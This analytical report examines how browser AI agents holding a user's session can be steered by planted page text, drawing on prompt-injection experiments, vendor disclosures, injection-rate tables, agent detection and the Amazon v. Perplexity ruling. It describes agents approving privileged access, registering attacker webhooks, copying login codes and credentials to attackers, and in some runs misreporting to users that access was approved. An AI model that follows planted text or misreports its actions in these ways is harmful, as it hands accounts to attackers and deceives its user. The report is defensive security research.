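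1Password probably asks Ana for approval when Claude requests a new login, but not when it fills a login she has already approved in that session. Neither company confirms this or says whether 1Password fills re-authentication prompts. Ana should assume that one approval may last for the whole session. In the worst case, her approval at 10:05 could let the agent re-authenticate as late as 19:05, and the last elevation window would end at 19:35. Requiring a one-time code wouldn't prevent this, because 1Password fills those too, but a prompt that accepted only a passkey would, because this integration doesn't support passkeys.

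1Password is more explicit about its integration with Browserbase, a company that runs remote browsers for agents. 1Password asks the user to approve each autofill request in that integration, and the two companies' software exchanges new keys after every fill. If that system can fill re-authentication prompts, Ana would have to approve each one. That is a better rule for elevation, and 1Password could adopt it for Claude by asking again whenever a page requests a password in an already open session.

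### How the methods meet the four conditions

| Method | Only Ana can produce the act | She sees what it allows | It covers one action | It works once and expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser with an older login | Yes, if the agent has no saved password or readable code | Only as far as the service's prompt explains it | No | No, her password opens a window |
| Imported cookie, elevation stored by identifier | Yes, but she performs it in another browser | No | No | No |
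| DBSC | No, Chrome signs by itself | No, she sees nothing | No | Each signature does, but Chrome can always make another |
| 1Password for Claude | Yes, for the first fill | She sees the login but not what follows | No | It expires, but the agent may be able to reuse it |

The separate browser works best at 10:07 because the service itself stops the agent. If Ana then types her password into the panel, the agent's session will count as recently re-authenticated for a while, so here too she should make sensitive changes in her own browser.

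Importing the cookie can remove that protection without any visible sign. When Ana enters her password in Chrome, the page mentions the billing address, or perhaps account settings in general. It can't show a warning that a second browser holds the same session, because the service has no record that she copied the cookie. In this respect an import is worse than a shared browser, where she can at least see the agent's tabs.

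DBSC requires no action from Ana, so it can't make elevation depend on her. It is still worth using against thieves, and it can keep elevated access on the device where she authenticated.

Of these methods, 1Password requires the strongest human approval. Ana must use her fingerprint to approve a prompt that appears outside the web page and accurately identifies the login. Her approval also ends sooner than Chrome's standing permission for Gemini to sign in with a saved password. But it covers only the login, after which the agent can attempt anything her role allows.

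The expiry applies only to the credential. The service's cookie can remain in Chrome after 1Password has discarded the password, although ITPro wrote that the biometric prompt eliminates persistent sessions. Unless Ana signs out or the session expires, the next agent task in that browser starts already signed in, and the agent doesn't need 1Password.

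## How page text can steer an agent that holds the user's session

An agent needs a session in Ana's account to fetch her invoice, whichever browser it uses. Once it has one, it decides what to do partly based on the text it reads. A note beside the invoice is only a hypothetical cause of the change at 10:07, but several research groups have written such notes and measured how often agents act on them.

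A note can add an administrator to Ana's account only if the agent follows it, the agent's browser holds a session for the service, and the service accepts the request. If $F$, $S$ and $A$ stand for those three events, the probability of harm is

$$P(F)\;\times\;P(S \mid F)\;\times\;P(A \mid F, S).$$

Better models and safeguards reduce $P(F)$. Keeping the agent's cookies separate from Ana's can reduce $P(S \mid F)$, and re-authentication can reduce $P(A \mid F, S)$. Most published experiments measure how often the agent follows the text in a test where it is already signed in and the service requires no further checks. Their results are therefore much more informative about models than about the choice between a shared browser and a remote one.

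### The confused deputy and its relatives on the web

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* described the underlying problem. In his example, as Hossen retells it, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) had permission to write to a file of billing records. It also let users name its output file. A user with no right to touch the billing records could enter the billing file's name, and the compiler would overwrite them. The compiler used its own permission without checking whether that permission should apply to a file the user had named.

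Capability systems, a different way of organising permissions, remove the problem by making the name of an object inseparable from the right to use it. In such a system, a user could only give a compiler a file that the user was already allowed to change. Cookies keep the right separate from the name, which makes cross-site request forgery possible.

Services usually defend against such forgery by putting an unpredictable value in their own forms and rejecting any submission that lacks it. The hostile page can make the browser send a request, but it can't read the value it would need to include.

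In clickjacking, a hostile page loads the service's genuine page in a disguised frame, so that a visitor who means to click on something else clicks a button in the service's real form. Services prevent clickjacking by instructing browsers not to display their pages inside another site's frame.

Neither defence distinguishes an agent's request from Ana's, because both check for irregularities in how the browser came to send it. The agent submits the service's own form, including the unpredictable value, from an ordinary tab, so there is no frame to block. The only irregularity at 10:07 is that somebody other than Ana chose the new administrator, and the request doesn't record who made that choice.

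### An agent that presses “Approve”

Hossen measured how often this happens with changes that give someone lasting access to an account. The agents ran in June 2026 on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. One test server hosted all the websites under separate host names, so the planted text and the form it led to were on different origins. Each agent received pages as text, without screenshots, and had up to 12 steps. Its prompt didn't mention security.

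In one scenario, the support engineer asks for a summary, and the planted note leads to a consent screen with a button marked "Approve access". In the other, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup steps in a guide. The guide lists an outside address to register as a webhook, where a service automatically sends notice of events. Whoever controls that address would receive the account's billing events from then on. The user delegated the setup work but never chose where the billing events should go.

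Each note was two sentences of ordinary workflow text, with no instruction to ignore the user's task. The server recorded which requests it completed, so the results don't rely on the agents' own reports.

| Condition | Runs | Runs in which the action completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 | 73 |
| Planted note, written policy in the agent's prompt | 10 | 7 |
| Planted note, check at the service | 70 | 0 |
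| Harmless note | 92 | 0 |
| User's task names the action, check at the service | 73 | 73 |

The undefended runs consist of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen showed an identifier for the requested access that contained the word "privileged". In ten of them, the screen also displayed a request to review the details before approving. GPT-5.5 reported one of the approvals to its user as progress on the task.

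The harmless notes make it unlikely that the agents would have made these changes unprompted, though the evidence is weaker than would be expected from 92 runs. In the consent scenario, the harmless page had no link to the consent screen, so the agent had no obvious way to get there. Only the 20 webhook runs kept the link to the settings page.

To test the written policy, Hossen added a paragraph to the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5 that declared page text untrusted and made the user's task the only authority for granting access. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, and one of ten legitimate approvals failed. With the same paragraph, only one of ten attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties by role and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens. The 95% intervals for the two attack success rates (35% to 93%, and 0.3% to 45%) overlap, so the size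 of the difference is uncertain. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a defence that a company has tested only on pages that label the attack as an attack.

The 73 out of 73 result also has a narrow scope, because each scenario used one directly worded note in plain view. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print, it worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four of ten runs and on GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, in none. Each combination of model and scenario had only five to ten runs, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

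The experiment's most important limit is that Hossen didn't test re-authentication. The test server had no login step and required only a click to approve access. The experiment therefore shows that a click on a consent screen doesn't prove a human made it, but not that re-authentication fails. A service that required Ana's security key at that moment would have stopped an agent that couldn't touch it, unless she had recently authenticated and the service skipped the prompt.

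Hossen's agent worked in its own Chromium browser, and the server treated every request from it as the user's. Ana's own Chrome would send the same request, and so would a cloud browser after she had logged in there, so the result gives no reason to prefer one browser design over another.

### Checking the request against the task

Because the session and the page's choices come together at the service, Hossen put the check there. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list $E$ of the access changes that the user's task names. When a request arrives, the service works out the change $x$ that it would make and completes the request only if

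$$x \in E.$$

For a consent screen, $x$ includes the application and the account, and for a webhook it is the address. Page text can influence which request the agent sends, but it can't alter a list the service received earlier.

Ana's request, "fetch the October invoice", doesn't mention an access change, so $E$ is empty and the service would reject the new administrator at 10:07, even though she authenticated seven minutes earlier. If she had asked the agent to add Ben Ortiz as an administrator, $E$ would contain only that change.

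The check didn't make the agents more careful. They sent the planted request in all 70 attack runs and often tried again after a rejection. The service rejected all 103 requests. The check also has to compare enough detail. In a further test, the user's task named one account and the consent page asked for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five of its runs, and only the comparison of account names blocked it. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and didn't submit the approval.

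A vague task produces an empty list. If the user asks the agent to complete whatever steps a guide gives, the service rejects the webhook address, hostile or harmless, and the user has to repeat the request with the address written out. How often that would annoy people depends on how they phrase their tasks, which the experiment didn't measure.

To run the check, a service must be told that an agent is driving the session, and it must receive the list $E$ through a channel that page text can't reach. Hossen's test server had both from the start. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange the same, because it controls both the agent and the application. An independent service would need the agent's provider, or other software on the user's side, to supply the list.

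A program or model also has to turn the user's words into that list. The program in the experiment recognised two fixed forms of sentence and treated everything else as naming no access change. A program that handled free text would sometimes miss access changes the user had named and sometimes list ones the user hadn't. If the agent's model wrote the list after it started reading pages, a planted note could influence the list too.

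This is close to the rule for single approvals, because it also checks the requested action. But software produces the list by interpreting an instruction, so Ana isn't the only one who can produce it. The agent can also make a permitted change twice, unless the service crosses off each entry when it is used.

Even when the check blocks the request, the note can still affect what the agent tells the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the check stopped, the agent's final answer listed approving access as a next step for the user, and in two more it wrongly reported that access had been approved. A user who followed that advice would press the button the check had stopped the agent from pressing, and would probably touch their security key if the service asked for it. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision to the user directly, since the agent's summary can include text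 from the page.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

The framework in Hossen's experiment let the agent read one origin and act on another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined how far commercial products let an agent do the same. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Chrome extension, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They made test pages with trivial facts about a fictional Alice and checked by hand what each agent read and did.

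Atlas in agent mode, Chrome, Anthropic's extension and Comet all met the preconditions for leaking data between sites. Their agents could read frames that a page embedded from another origin, and could type into pages. If such an agent followed instructions in a hostile page's text, it could copy private content from an embedded frame into a form the attacker controls. An embedded advertisement could use the same method to take private content from the page around it.

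Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only on Atlas, where it worked in both directions. They found no working injection for the other three agents, but they weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one. In their basic test, the user asked the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, and the other three refused. This test is easier for an attacker than a real injection, because the user has told the agent to follow the page. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack.

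The finding closest to Ana's case is that, if an injection succeeded, the same four agents could fill in and submit a form on another site where the user was signed in. Anthropic's extension could also run its own code inside a page, including in frames from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this by instructing the extension themselves.

Atlas's agent and Anthropic's extension could also read a password in a field that showed only dots. If Ana typed her password at 10:00 on a page where such an agent was working, the agent might still have it at 10:31, when the service asked for it again. Entering the password would then no longer require her to be present.

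Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer mainly because their agents did less. The browsers gave them no content from embedded frames, and the versions tested couldn't type into pages. But Edge's Copilot was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different origins at once. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in the four permissive products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. In their paper, they recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. In an April 2026 FAQ, they advise caution instead and warn particularly about Anthropic's extension.

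All seven products ran on the user's computer, so the study can't compare local browsers with remote ones. It does allow a useful comparison within one product, Atlas. Every agent saw pages as the signed-in user would, but Atlas's agent did so only after the user switched it to logged-in mode. Before the switch, separate cookies kept personal content off the page. There is no reason to expect that they also made the model less likely to follow the page's instructions.

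### A same-origin policy for agents

The security company Trail of Bits analyzed several unnamed products in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Its main recommendation was to extend the same-origin policy to agents. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often existing agents would violate such a policy, then built one in June.

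In the benchmark, the agent first helps the user with a page that contains private information, such as an email account or an insurance record. It then does an unrelated task, such as replying to a post, on a page from another origin where an attacker has planted text asking for that information. The pages were mostly synthetic. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

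Across all pairs of sites, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was a Google form, which the attacker could control completely, and in 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub issue. The researchers had to run these two browsers by hand, so they tested each pair only three times. BrowserOS, an open-source browser that they could test automatically, leaked the data in 3% to 100% of runs with GPT-5.4, depending on the pair.

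Wang and colleagues also report violations without any attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the frame's content every time. Whether that is a failure is debatable, because the user asked for everything on the page. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text, the researchers saw no violations.

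Their remedy, SOPGuard, tracks where the agent's information came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, the browser labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new from what it has read, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels of its sources.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, the browser compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
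4. If any label differs, the browser stops and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

With $O_x$ as the set of origins behind text $x$, and $o(w)$ as the origin of the page $w$ where the agent wants to type it, the browser asks the user if

$$\exists\, o \in O_x \ \text{ such that }\ o \ne o(w).$$

SOPGuard has the agent's own model infer which sources the text it writes came from. Labelling all of that text with every site the agent has visited would be simpler, but it would trigger constant prompts. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the inferred labels closely matched those of human annotators, even with ten origins. In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced violations in the benchmark to zero and made tasks 2% to 6% slower, without measurably reducing how many the agent completed.

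Filters designed to recognise planted text did worse. Wang and colleagues tested five, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

SOPGuard would be useful at 10:31. If the service asked for an emailed code and the agent copied it from Ana's mailbox, the code would carry the mailbox's label, and the browser would stop before typing it into the service's page. Ana would then have to decide whether to allow the transfer. She might well approve, since login codes are meant to be copied from email to the service.

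A same-origin policy would probably do nothing at 10:07. If the note is on the invoice page, the new administrator's name comes from the same origin as the form, so there is no transfer between sites to detect. Chrome's origin limits have a similar gap, since they can't keep the agent off one page of a site it needs. The policy's check runs only when the agent types text, so pressing "Approve access" in Hossen's consent scenario wouldn't trigger it. It would catch the webhook, because the agent copies an address from one origin into a form on another. Controlling where information goes only partly controls who may change an account.

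Information can also cross between sites without the agent typing it. *AgentTell* (2026) examines what a site can infer about a user's state on another site from the choices an agent makes during an ordinary task, with no planted text and the same-origin policy intact. Its benchmark covers six models and 9,760 sessions. SOPGuard's check on typed text isn't designed to catch this kind of leak.

### Codes and credentials taken from signed-in accounts

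Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 20 August 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that an agent can complete an authentication step by itself. It describes an attack on Comet, a competitor to Brave's own browser, that began with hidden text in a Reddit comment. The user asked Comet only to summarise the page. The agent found the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's signed-in Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply, where the attacker could see them and use them to log in to the account.

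The user did nothing after asking for the summary, so emailed codes were a real weakness in a product people were using. The demonstration did not measure a success rate.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, but after publication Chaikin and Sahib added that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Before Comet's launch, Perplexity had also commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits, whose *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

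In June 2026, LayerX, a browser security company, published a test of six tools: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that all six failed. A hostile page presented the task as a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. Each agent accepted this framing, opened the user's work repository on GitHub, copied what looked like login credentials, and passed them to the attacker. The file LayerX used was harmless.

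LayerX notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, so the versions LayerX tested were older than the June report suggests. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. LayerX found that Anthropic's fix didn't work, and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. As with Brave's attack, the six successes show that the attack could work in those versions but don't measure how often it would.

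LayerX wants browsers to ask the user before an agent reads from a signed-in account. These prompts would interrupt both attacks, but also Ana's invoice task and nearly every other task for which people give an agent their logins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which people didn't reliably notice security warnings and became less careful when prompted often.

### Injection rates from a developer's own tests

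Developers also estimate $P(F)$, usually as the share of attacks that succeed in a fixed set of scenarios. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus models. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, from February 2026, and The Decoder reported the later figures.

| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
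|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
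| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

A single success rate for Opus 4.6 means little without the test conditions. Across the four results, the model looked immune or highly vulnerable depending on what it was operating and how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was lower, which suggests that attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

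Opus 5 resists injection better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists browser use among the areas that improved most. Anthropic has since announced two newer models, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a result of zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation of its browser extension used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. That is more demanding than a fixed list of attacks, but it may still miss a new kind of approach, like LayerX's game.

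These rates also don't measure the dependence on a human act. If Opus 5 ignored every planted note, Ana's account would be much safer, but at 10:07 the service would still accept a new administrator from an agent that had misread a menu. A model's injection rate doesn't distinguish the designs either, because a provider can use the same model in the user's browser and in a separate one.

### The same attack on a shared and a remote browser

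None of these experiments ran the same attack on an agent in the user's own browser and on one in a remote browser. But we know what each attack needed, so we can work out where isolation would have interrupted it. Suppose Ana's cloud browser is signed in only to her company's account, while her own browser is signed in to all her accounts. Suppose also that the agent follows the planted text in both browsers and that no service asks for re-authentication.

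| Attack | What the agent needs | Ana's own browser | Ana's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen's access approval, for the company's account | A session in that account | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Brave's theft of a login code | A signed-in mailbox | Succeeds | Stops at the mailbox |
| LayerX's theft of credentials | A signed-in GitHub account | Succeeds | Stops at GitHub |
| The leak measured by Wang and colleagues | Private data the agent has read earlier | Succeeds | Succeeds, but only with the company's data |

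Isolation helps when an attack has to move from the task's site to another account, but not when the attacker wants the account that the task requires, as in Ana's case. The table assumes that she has saved no other logins in the cloud browser and connected no apps.

A direct comparison would have to use the same model, planted text and service in both browsers, and control when each session last authenticated. If Ana had authenticated recently in only one browser, an agent following the same note could add an administrator there but meet a password prompt in the other. An experiment that ignored those times could therefore make either design look safer.

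## Whether a website can tell the agent from the person

A service could apply a stricter rule to an agent than to its user, for example by asking for Ana's password before every sensitive change the agent makes, but it must first identify the agent's requests. Hossen built that information into the test server that blocked every planted request, but an independent service has to work it out from the requests it receives. ChatGPT's cloud browser makes this easier by signing its requests, while requests from an agent in Ana's own browser look much like hers.

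### How the cloud browser signs a request

OpenAI uses a method called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, defines the method. The paper is a draft for the IETF, which develops internet standards, and its current version expires on 5 March 2027.

According to OpenAI, each request from the cloud browser carries three extra headers:

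- `Signature-Agent` gives the address `https://chatgpt.com`, where OpenAI publishes its public keys.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature was made, when it expires and which key made it.
- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

Suppose the agent requests Ana's list of invoices. The service, or a company that filters traffic for it, verifies the request in these steps:

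1. It reads the address in `Signature-Agent` and fetches OpenAI's public keys from a fixed location there. It can keep a copy for later requests.
2. It picks the key named in `Signature-Input`.
3. It reassembles the covered parts from the request it received and checks the signature against them.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

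If all this succeeds, someone with one of OpenAI's private keys signed those parts of the request. An impostor can write `https://chatgpt.com` in the header but can't produce a matching signature. Sites have traditionally relied on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, but any program can copy it.

The signature also doesn't depend on the model's judgment, because the browser adds the headers. If a planted note leads the model to submit the administrator form, the request should still include them.

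### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major leave user authentication and delegation out of the protocol, and they discourage keys tied to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. So the service recognises Ana by her cookie and OpenAI's browser by the signature, but neither reveals anything about the task she gave the agent.

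The signature may not cover the action. It has to cover the site's host name, but if it covers nothing else in the request, it stays valid for any page and any form contents on that host until it expires. Someone who captured the headers from the invoice request could attach them to a different request to the same host. A signer can also cover the page's path and a digest of the form's contents, but the draft doesn't require either.

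The service may also be unable to tell when the user has taken over from the agent. OpenAI describes the headers as part of every request and mentions no exception for when the user is in control. If there is none, the service receives the same kind of signature whether the agent submits the form or Ana takes over and presses the button herself. The draft allows signers to add and sign their own headers, so OpenAI could mark requests sent during takeover. This would be useful, but the service would have only OpenAI's word that a person was in control, which is weaker evidence than an act the service can check for itself.

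South wants agents to prove what their users have allowed them to do while remaining distinguishable from those users. Web Bot Auth provides only a way to distinguish them. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a file in which a provider describes its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. The stated purpose covers the agent in general, so the service couldn't learn from it that Ana had asked only for an invoice.

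### Agents on the user's own device

Perplexity's Comet is the best-documented case of a local agent that did not identify itself. In the appeals-court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) places Perplexity's decision not to use a distinctive user-agent string at the core of the dispute. Such a string would have let Amazon see that a user had activated an AI agent and block the agent.

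A service can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from a person or from a program hiding that it is one. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests carry no signature. A site can ask for one, normally by refusing the request until it arrives, but Ana's browser has no signing key when she browses by herself. A service that required signatures would therefore lock out its human users.

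Signing is also harder for a local agent. OpenAI can protect a private key on its own servers, but if it shipped the same key inside an extension, anyone who installed the extension could try to extract it. OpenAI could instead sign each request remotely, which adds delay, or give every installation its own key, which makes users easier to track.

A browser with a built-in agent is in a better position because it can distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. If Chrome marked only the requests that resulted from the agent's clicks, the service could let Ana use her elevation window and refuse it to the agent, even though both send the same cookie. That would stop the change at 10:07 without any extra prompts for Ana. It wouldn't work perfectly, because a page's scripts can send a request some time after a click, and the browser would have to determine whether Ana or the agent caused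 it.

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

If an agent carries no identifying mark, a website has to infer from the browser's behavior whether an agent or a person is using it. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents included Comet, Claude's Chrome extension, Manus and the since-discontinued Atlas. Each agent completed 1,000 trials.

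The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise each agent and to separate agents from humans. A classifier using only technical attributes of the browser, such as fonts and screen size, reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false matches lower the score. These attributes mostly describe the computer, so Atlas, Claude and the open-source Browser Use looked identical on the same Mac. The measurements came from scripts in the page, so they don't show whether any of the products marks its requests in some other way.

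Typing, scrolling and mouse movement raised the score to 0.9994. Claude normally filled a text field without pressing any keys, and when the researchers told it to type, it held each key for less than a millisecond. ChatGPT's earlier remote agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly than any agent.

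A real service would probably get worse results. The researchers tested the classifier on further trials of the same agents doing the same tasks, and all the humans were undergraduates at one university. People who paste text or use a password manager also fill in fields without typing, and a provider could make its agent's typing look more human. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

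Existing detectors miss some agents partly because they sort visitors only into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three such detectors let between 30% and 39% of AI agents pass as human. When AI agents were added as a third category, none passed as human. But all the agents ran on Playwright, a browser automation tool, and detection relied on how such tools generate clicks and keystrokes. An agent that generates them differently might still get through. Some developers also try to prevent detection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six popular agents and found stealth features in all the open-source ones.

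Detection errors are easier to tolerate if the service responds to a suspected agent with a password prompt instead of a block. A person wrongly taken for an agent then loses only a few seconds. Missed agents are the main problem, because a service that relies on detection can't guarantee that its rule will hold whatever the agent does.

### What a service could do if it knew

Websites can already set rules for agents that identify themselves. OpenAI gives instructions for Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, which filter traffic for websites and verify the cloud browser's signatures automatically. HUMAN also has a page where a site can adjust each agent's permissions. These rules mostly affect whether traffic gets through. To control elevation, the site's own software has to use the result of the signature check when it handles a sensitive request.

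The table shows how three policies would work at 10:07 if Ana had re-authenticated in the agent's browser at 10:00. It assumes that an agent in her own browser sends no mark and that the service doesn't detect it by other means.

| Policy | Agent in the signed cloud browser | Agent in Ana's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse sensitive changes in requests marked as an agent's | Refuses | Accepts |
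| Ask for the password before each sensitive change in a marked request | Asks | Accepts |
| Ask for the password before every sensitive change by anyone | Asks | Asks |

Refusing the agent's request is simplest, and Ana can still make the change in her own browser. But the service would also refuse her when she takes over the agent's browser, because her requests would carry the agent's signature. If the service instead asks for her password each time, she can take over and enter it, and the service then executes the waiting request without opening an elevation window.

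The service can't stop Ana from getting around either policy for marked requests. If she finds the refusals annoying, she can move the task to OpenAI's Chrome extension, where the service may not recognise the agent. If the service asks everyone, it doesn't need to recognise agents, but people who have never used one see more prompts.

### Why an agent might stay unmarked

The provider of a cloud browser has good reason to sign its requests, because a signature gives websites grounds to let through data-centre traffic they might otherwise challenge. A local agent has less to gain from identifying itself. Its requests already come from a home or office connection with the user's own cookies, and identifying itself mainly makes it easy to block. So the agents that can use a person's existing elevation have the least incentive to reveal themselves.

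Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials, though Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon wants such agents to operate openly and to respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Operating openly would, however, make an agent easier for Amazon to refuse. Amazon has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep other companies' agents out, because it has launched AI agents of its own.

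Hostile sites can use the same information. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site could recognise AI agents and show them a poisoned page that human visitors never see. The site could also identify the underlying model and choose an attack known to work on it. If the agent's browser signs every request, the site doesn't need to detect the agent. This seems less dangerous than an unrecognised agent in an elevated session, since attackers can already plant text that every visitor receives. However, a page shown only to agents is harder for anyone else to notice and report.

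### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in the Amazon store, then sued it in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers.

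Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that on 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An earlier ruling supported treating these permissions as separate. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their logins. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had paused the Amazon injunction before it took effect.

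On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith reasoned that this means a person or company. Comet's agent is a tool, so the court had to decide whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. It concluded that Perplexity probably had not, and that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that browser and send back instructions, which the court did not consider entry into Amazon's system.

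Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, so the agent's autonomous actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and argued that the agent has no intent beyond what the user directs. The court found that neither side's precedents fit the case perfectly. It was also reluctant to read a criminal law broadly, partly because Amazon's reading could make ordinary users liable for helping Perplexity.

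Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" and to the evidence in the case. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and whether different facts could show enough control over the agent to count as access. Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the request, complaining that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

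The case continues in the district court. Constantin reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August decision rests on a record in which those servers never contact Amazon's, so new evidence about them could matter a great deal.

The court did not rule on remote browsers, but its reasoning offers them less protection because a remote browser connects to the website from the provider's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. If providers follow that advice, they will move agents into users' own browsers, where websites have more trouble recognising them.

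### The user's access and the user's act

By the court's reasoning, one could say that Ana accessed her company's account at 10:07 with the help of an agent. That may be a fair account of who entered the service's computers, but it does not establish who chose the new administrator. Perplexity argued that an agent has no intent beyond its user's directions, which assumes that the agent follows those directions. Ana's agent did not follow hers at 10:07. The court had no such incident before it. It considered Amazon's evidence of security risks only as a reason for an injunction, and found that evidence weak.

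As with the argument from delegation, holding Ana answerable for the change is not evidence that she made it. If she disputed the change, a signed request would help her somewhat by showing that the form came from OpenAI's cloud browser. But the signature alone couldn't rule out that she pressed the button there herself during a takeover.

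## Approvals that cover one action instead of a whole session

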